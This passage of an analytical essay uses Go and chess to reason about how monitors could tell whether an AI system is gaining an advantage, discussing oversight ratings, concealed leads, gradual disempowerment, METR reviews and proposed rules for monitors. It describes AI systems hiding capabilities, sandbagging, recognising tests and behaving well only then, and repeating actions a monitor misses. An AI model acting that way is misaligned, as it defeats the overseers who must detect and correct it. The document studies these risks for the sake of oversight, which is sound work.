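- between *g*₁ and *g*₂, it rises by α points for every point of general ability;
- above *g*₂, it stays at its maximum, because the model already plays as well as the game allows.

Noughts and crosses has a low *g*₂, since two players who know the game will always draw, even if one is much cleverer. If a Guard is 400 points below a Houdini in general ability and both are on the same line with slope α, the gap in the game is 200 points when α is 0.5, and the Guard succeeds 24% of the time. When α is 1.5, the gap is 600 points and the Guard succeeds 3% of the time. A judge therefore does best in a game where general ability matters little, or where its own rating rises faster than its opponent's.

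Engels and colleagues tested the curve on a counting game in which players take turns adding to a total and race to reach 21. Language models wrote programs to play it, and the programs' ratings roughly followed the curve's three stretches.

The curve assumes that a single number can represent general ability. Engels and colleagues took their ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer, so a model that is good at pleasing people may look more able than it is. The formula also assumes that results depend only on the difference between two ratings. The program that beat KataGo with ring attacks loses to amateurs, whom KataGo beats, and no set of ratings can represent all three results. Applying the formula to debates also assumes that the two debaters oppose each other, although capable systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

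### Missing facts, misjudged facts and persuasion

A judge may fail by lacking a relevant fact, by giving a known fact the wrong weight, or by abandoning a sound view because of an argument or a reputation. The experiments with language models mostly mix these causes. Wen and colleagues' readers had the whole passage but too little time to read it, and they were also shown an invented quotation or statistic. To separate the causes, one could give some judges unlimited time and no argument. If they still made mistakes, they would be weighing the facts badly. If they made mistakes only after reading the argument, they would have been persuaded by it.

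The evidence from board games is mainly about how observers weigh what they can see, because the whole board is visible and AlphaGo offered them no arguments. The reviewer who called game 5 undecided counted Lee's secure territory correctly and saw AlphaGo's wall facing the centre, but couldn't judge the wall's value. Players in the five-second chess experiment also saw the whole position, but only briefly.

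A judge who can see the whole board can still miss facts that lie many moves ahead, as the grandmaster missed the queen sacrifice. Hidden engine help is not visible on the board, and players were poor at detecting it.

We can learn much less about persuasion from board games. The closest case is Kasparov's resignation in a drawn position, if he trusted Deep Blue's play because of its reputation. Commentators misjudged AlphaGo without it trying to persuade them, so we can't tell from their errors how much worse they would have done if it had been able to argue.

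Each cause needs a different remedy. More time or better access helps judges who are missing facts, and lessons like the grandmasters' may help those who weigh the facts badly. A debate can bring out a missing fact or counter a persuasive falsehood, but the judge still has to weigh what both sides say. Max, for example, played the capture after hearing the honest adviser call it a blunder.

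## What carries over to judging whether an AI is gaining an advantage

While AlphaGo was winning its third game against Lee, Yudkowsky argued that the match illustrated a larger danger. He wrote that people facing a smarter opponent may not find out that they have lost, or even that they are in trouble, until the contest is over. He was worried about an AI whose goals conflict with those of its makers.

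Noticing such a conflict would be the job of a monitor, a person or program assigned to judge whether an AI system is doing something harmful or gaining unwanted influence. Yudkowsky doesn't set out his argument in steps, but it has roughly five:

1. Observers judge a contest by a quantity they can see, such as territory.
2. The stronger side pursues something else, such as its chance of winning.
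3. When the stronger side is very good at getting what it pursues, the two quantities stop moving together.
4. Clear feedback arrives only when the contest ends.
5. So observers may not know that they are losing.

AlphaGo's best way of winning turned out not to require an early lead in territory, which was not part of its goal. Human players usually win by building such a lead, and people had expected a strong engine to do the same. Yudkowsky notes that the best solution to a problem is often at an extreme of what is possible, where it may lack features people consider typical. He also suspected that Lee was keeping visible territory while giving up winning chances he couldn't see.

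Yudkowsky expected stronger engines to show within a few years whether his suspicion was right. For game 1, the later analysis that Go Magic reports supports it. That doesn't settle how far his argument applies beyond Go, and some steps of the argument are stronger than others.

### When a visible quantity misleads

It is obvious what observers of a Go game will count, but people who worry about the influence of AI have to choose a measure, and they disagree about what it means. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a dispute between Nathan Calvin, a critic of AI companies, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Calvin complained, among other things, that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. Amodei regards this as ordinary business.

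The figure doesn't show whether people could take the work back, so it can't settle the dispute. Suppose a company hands 26% of its development tasks to an AI and keeps the share there for three years. At first, the engineers who used to do those tasks still work there and could resume them within a week. Three years later they have left, and resuming would take a year. The share hasn't changed, but the company depends on the AI far more. Similarly, a steady one-point lead in Go becomes more decisive as the game goes on.

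What developers reward determines whether the stronger side pursues something other than the visible quantity. If an engine maximises its score, observers can see its lead in the score. KataGo, which gets a small extra reward for points, shows more of its lead than AlphaGo did. However, an engine with a hidden goal can still build a large visible lead, as SAI did when it won by large margins as Black.

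Observers can overestimate language models, whereas the commentators in Seoul underestimated AlphaGo. Developers often reward a model for answers that people approve of, so what observers can see is nearly the same as what the model is trained to achieve. Approval then rises faster than quality, as it did when Wen and colleagues' judges accepted wrong answers. A monitor who has learned only from Go would be looking for underestimation instead.

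The claim that feedback comes only at the end is the weakest part of the argument. Even in Seoul, observers learned a good deal from Lee's failed attack in game 3 before he resigned. Observers of AI have since had a clearer warning than any commentator got in 2016. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, refers to a recent wave of incidents in which AI systems behaved in ways their developers didn't intend. Anthropic and OpenAI then both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety.

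These incidents are a biased sample, though, because people only hear about behaviour that someone caught. A careful system will produce far fewer reported incidents than a clumsy one. A fall in the number of incidents could therefore mean either that systems have become safer or that they have become better at avoiding notice.

So the argument supports only the weak claim that Yudkowsky made, that observers *may* not know they are losing. A position that looks even may in fact be even, and the argument does not make it likely that an AI is currently ahead.

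### Accidental and deliberate concealment

Yudkowsky said that AlphaGo's understated lead "isn't deliberate… probably". AlphaGo's forecasts came from self-play, so it probably had no model of human players and no information that its opponent was Lee. The "probably" allows for DeepMind having built this version to exploit people, or having picked it because it did well against them.

He contrasts this with an AI that recognises a conflict between its goals and its developers'. Such an AI would have a reason to hide how capable it is and show no sign of trouble until it was nearly certain to succeed. AlphaGo's games show that experts can miss a lead that nobody is hiding, which makes it harder to be confident that they would notice a hidden one. The games are not evidence that any AI will hide its capabilities in this way.

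Whether an AI conceals its position by accident or on purpose matters a great deal to a monitor, because accidental concealment doesn't adapt. AlphaGo would have played the same moves whether or not anyone was counting points, so people could study its games, learn what its leads looked like, and judge later games better. DeepMind's team could also read its estimated win rate off a screen. That number was sometimes wrong, as in game 4, but AlphaGo had no means of falsifying it. An AI that conceals its position on purpose may change its behaviour when the monitor changes methods, and the monitor can't put much trust in what it reports about its own chances.

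Cheating at chess is a closer comparison than AlphaGo because a cheat wants to look like an ordinary player. People were barely better than chance at spotting cheats, and statistical detection over a whole match worked much better against frequent engine use than against occasional use.

If a monitor has a 10% chance of catching each harmful action, and the chances are independent, it has a 41% chance of catching at least one of five actions and a 99.5% chance of catching at least one of fifty. An AI that needs many small steps to gain influence would therefore be much easier to catch than one that needs a few well-chosen ones. But the chances would no longer be independent if the AI had learned what the monitor misses, because it could repeat the same undetectable action fifty times.

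Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats deliberate concealment as a practical problem. One of its main claims is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also considers "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms a little on many tasks. The limitations it lists include the possibility that the models have stronger covert capabilities, or recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes. A model that recognises a test can behave well until the test ends, whereas AlphaGo played the same way in an exhibition as in a match with a million dollars at stake.

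### What a game supplies and the world doesn't

Go has fixed rules, two players and a result that both sides accept. An observer who misjudges a game finds out within hours and can then use a stronger engine to see when the mistake began. A person judging whether an AI is gaining influence can't rely on any of this.

The lack of an agreed result is probably the most serious gap. AlphaGo's network learned to estimate win rates from millions of finished games. No comparable record exists of AI systems that gained or failed to gain control over something important, so nobody can train an evaluator on those outcomes or check whether the outcomes it rates at 84% happen 84% of the time. Even the term "advantage" is unclear outside a game. In Go, every gain for Black is a loss for White, but a company and the AI it uses can both gain influence, whether or not a competitor loses any.

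Yudkowsky thought that observers would find it harder to judge an AI in the real world than in Go. People completely understand the rigid rules of Go, and AlphaGo still surprised them. His real-world example is cooling a house. An eleventh-century inventor who saw a diagram of an air conditioner would have thought it looked stupid, because nobody at the time knew how pressure and heat are related. Go professionals could recognise every legal move even when they misjudged it, but people watching an AI in the real world may not recognise that something is a move.

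But open rules also give people options that Lee didn't have. He couldn't stop the match to have AlphaGo inspected, or bring in a second engine to choose his next move. Companies and governments can switch a system off, restrict its access, or have one AI check another. They can do this on suspicion, without proving that they are behind. These options are useful mainly while the system is still easy to remove, so it is again important to notice an advantage early.

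### Slow change and whether anyone would notice

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan reject the idea of a contest decided by superior intelligence. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit the pace of that transformation more than the models' capability will.

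Kapoor and colleagues give medicine as an example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but a promising drug must then go through years of clinical trials and wait for patients, regulators and hospitals. A game engine faces no such delay, because it can play a winning move as soon as it finds one. Kapoor and colleagues complain that many AI executives, and some of the industry's strongest critics, treat superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as so powerful that such obstacles won't matter.

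*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, objects to thinking of AI as a separate species and compares it to electricity and the internet. If that is right, a board game is a bad model for AI because it makes the AI an opponent.

Kapoor and colleagues also report a test in which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. They take this as early evidence of a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. The field is moving fast, and they plan to repeat the test with newer models. For now, the result suggests that an AI's strength at well-defined tasks, of which Go is an extreme case, may overstate what it can do elsewhere.

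If they are right about the pace, observers will have far more time and more intermediate results to learn from than the commentators had in Seoul. They may still not notice a loss of influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control through slow change, without any AI planning to take it.

Their argument starts from the fact that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers. As AI does more of the work, they need people less. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue by taxing the profits of AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens than one that depends on taxing their wages. Changes in one area also reinforce changes in another, since economic power brings political and cultural influence.

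Each step could look reasonable and bring real benefits, so no single event would alarm anyone. The nearest comparison is Game 2 in Seoul, where AlphaGo's lead grew out of many small gains. But in this scenario no player is trying to win, so most of the argument from games doesn't apply. Observers could fail to notice that they are losing the ability to change course simply because nobody routinely measures it.

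Both groups think that institutions matter and that the change may take a long time, but they disagree about whether institutions will protect people. Kapoor and colleagues call existing institutions an important source of stability, though one that needs serious reform. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same institutions become less responsive to people as they rely less on human participation. Which group is right should depend partly on whether organisations that have already adopted AI widely can still reverse a decision when the people affected want them to. Researchers could at least study this before the change is complete.

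### What outside evaluators could establish in 2026

METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, has come closest to serving as a second engine. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right.

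Jurkovic and colleagues' reason for agreeing matters as much as the verdict. They relied mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After they saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, its monitoring also looked weaker to them than it had from the public evidence.

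An AI's limited capability is good evidence that it is safe today, but not once it becomes more capable. Similarly, it would have been fair to tell Lee Sedol that he was safe because the engine was still weak, for most Go engines until shortly before AlphaGo. Once the engine is strong, someone has to be able to tell from the position who is winning.

METR is also finding it harder to say how strong the models are. In June 2026 METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities. The model had visible weaknesses, including poor choices about which measures of success to focus on in an open-ended research task. Other evidence suggested that it was roughly in line with the existing trend, and METR thought it probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. But when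 a model passes nearly all of a test, the result doesn't show how much stronger the model might be, just as AlphaGo's 5–0 win over Fan Hui showed that AlphaGo was stronger but not by how much. In November a METR study by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

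A second review shows how late an outside warning can come, even when the audit is quick. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low. But it finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold Anthropic had set for AI-automated research. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks after 15 July.

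Monitors of AI agents face a related difficulty. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports, based on the UK AI Security Institute's tests, that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

### Rules for monitors

The evidence from Go and chess suggests six rules for judging whether an AI is gaining an advantage. These rules are inferences, and each has a drawback.

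Monitors should estimate the chance of an outcome instead of adding up what they can already see. Asking "How much of our work does the AI do?" is like counting territory in Go. A better question would be "If we decided to replace this system next year, how likely is it that we could do so within a month?", although people have to answer it largely by judgement. A company can sometimes find out by switching the system off for a week, but this is expensive, and no one can do the same with a whole economy.

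It also helps to ask what the developers trained the system to maximise, and which things that observers care about were not part of the reward. Someone who knew in 2016 that points were not part of AlphaGo's reward had good reason to distrust a count of points. The answer is less useful for a language model. AlphaGo's search explicitly compared moves by their estimated value, but developers can't identify a single quantity that a language model uses to compare its options. A model may also have learned something other than what its developers wanted to reward. Cotra notes that it is hard to tell whether training has made models safer or merely taught them to do well on the companies' alignment tests.

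Commentators who can see KataGo's analysis make fewer of the mistakes that commentators made in 2016, so people monitoring an AI should likewise consult independent evaluators about as strong as the system. Similar strength is hard to combine with independence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* includes a review of the risk assessment by Claude, which is strong enough but not independent. Outside evaluators depend on the company for access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could therefore publish its main conclusions only without the material others would need to check them.

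Shared blind spots, like the one that ring attacks exploited in several Go engines, reduce the value of a second evaluator even when it has full access. Suppose two evaluators each miss 20% of dangerous cases. If their misses are independent, only 4% of dangerous cases will be missed by both. If half of each evaluator's misses come from a shared blind spot and the rest are independent, that figure rises to about 11%.

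Handicap tests measured the gap between SAI and its human opponent better than winning margins did, and a developer could adapt them to test an AI monitor. The developer could give an AI harmful tasks in a sealed test environment, where the developer knows what the AI is attempting, and see how often the monitor catches it. If the monitor fails, the developer can give the AI less time or fewer tools until the monitor succeeds. The handicap required shows how far the monitor falls short. If the monitor succeeds without the AI being handicapped, the developer can handicap the monitor instead to measure its margin. The method depends on the AI trying its hardest. SAI always played to win, but a model that recognises the test might hold back, which would make the monitor look better than it is.

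Monitors should also write down their forecasts as numbers and score them later. Such a record from Seoul would have shown when each commentator noticed AlphaGo's lead. Companies mostly describe their risk estimates in words. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records that Anthropic judged the risk of sabotage by two earlier models to be "very low but not negligible". A year later the company called the risk from misalignment low. The two assessments cover somewhat different risks, but even if they covered the same one, no one could tell from the wording whether the estimate had risen, or by how much.

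Scoring forecasts works badly for the outcomes that matter most. If one forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe at 2% a year and another at 10%, it would take about 27 uneventful years to favour the lower forecast by ten to one, assuming constant risk. Monitors would have to score smaller predictions, such as how many serious incidents an outside audit will find or whether the next model will pass a given test. A forecaster can be good at these and still be wrong about catastrophes.

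Finally, when the capability gap is large, "it looks even" should count as weak evidence. The table assumes that a monitor starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that an AI has gained an important advantage, and that if it hasn't, the monitor correctly finds nothing wrong 90% of the time.

| Real advantages that the monitor misses | Chance of an advantage after the monitor finds nothing wrong |
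|---|---|
| 10% | 3% |
| 30% | 8% |
| 60% | 14% |
| 80% | 18% |
| 90% | 20% |

A capable monitor that finds nothing can almost dismiss the suspicion. One that misses nine advantages in ten learns very little from finding nothing, because it would probably have found nothing even if the AI had an advantage. The 20% and the miss rates are invented, and nobody knows the real miss rates for current systems. METR doubts whether Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, which is in effect a doubt about which row applies.

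This rule is the easiest to abuse. Someone who discounts every reassuring observation can never learn that a system is safe, and will treat a harmless AI like a dangerous one. The table doesn't support that, since the suspicion stays at 20% even in the bottom row. To lower it, the monitor needs evidence that doesn't depend on reading the position, such as a demonstrated limit on what the AI can do or a successful trial of working without it.
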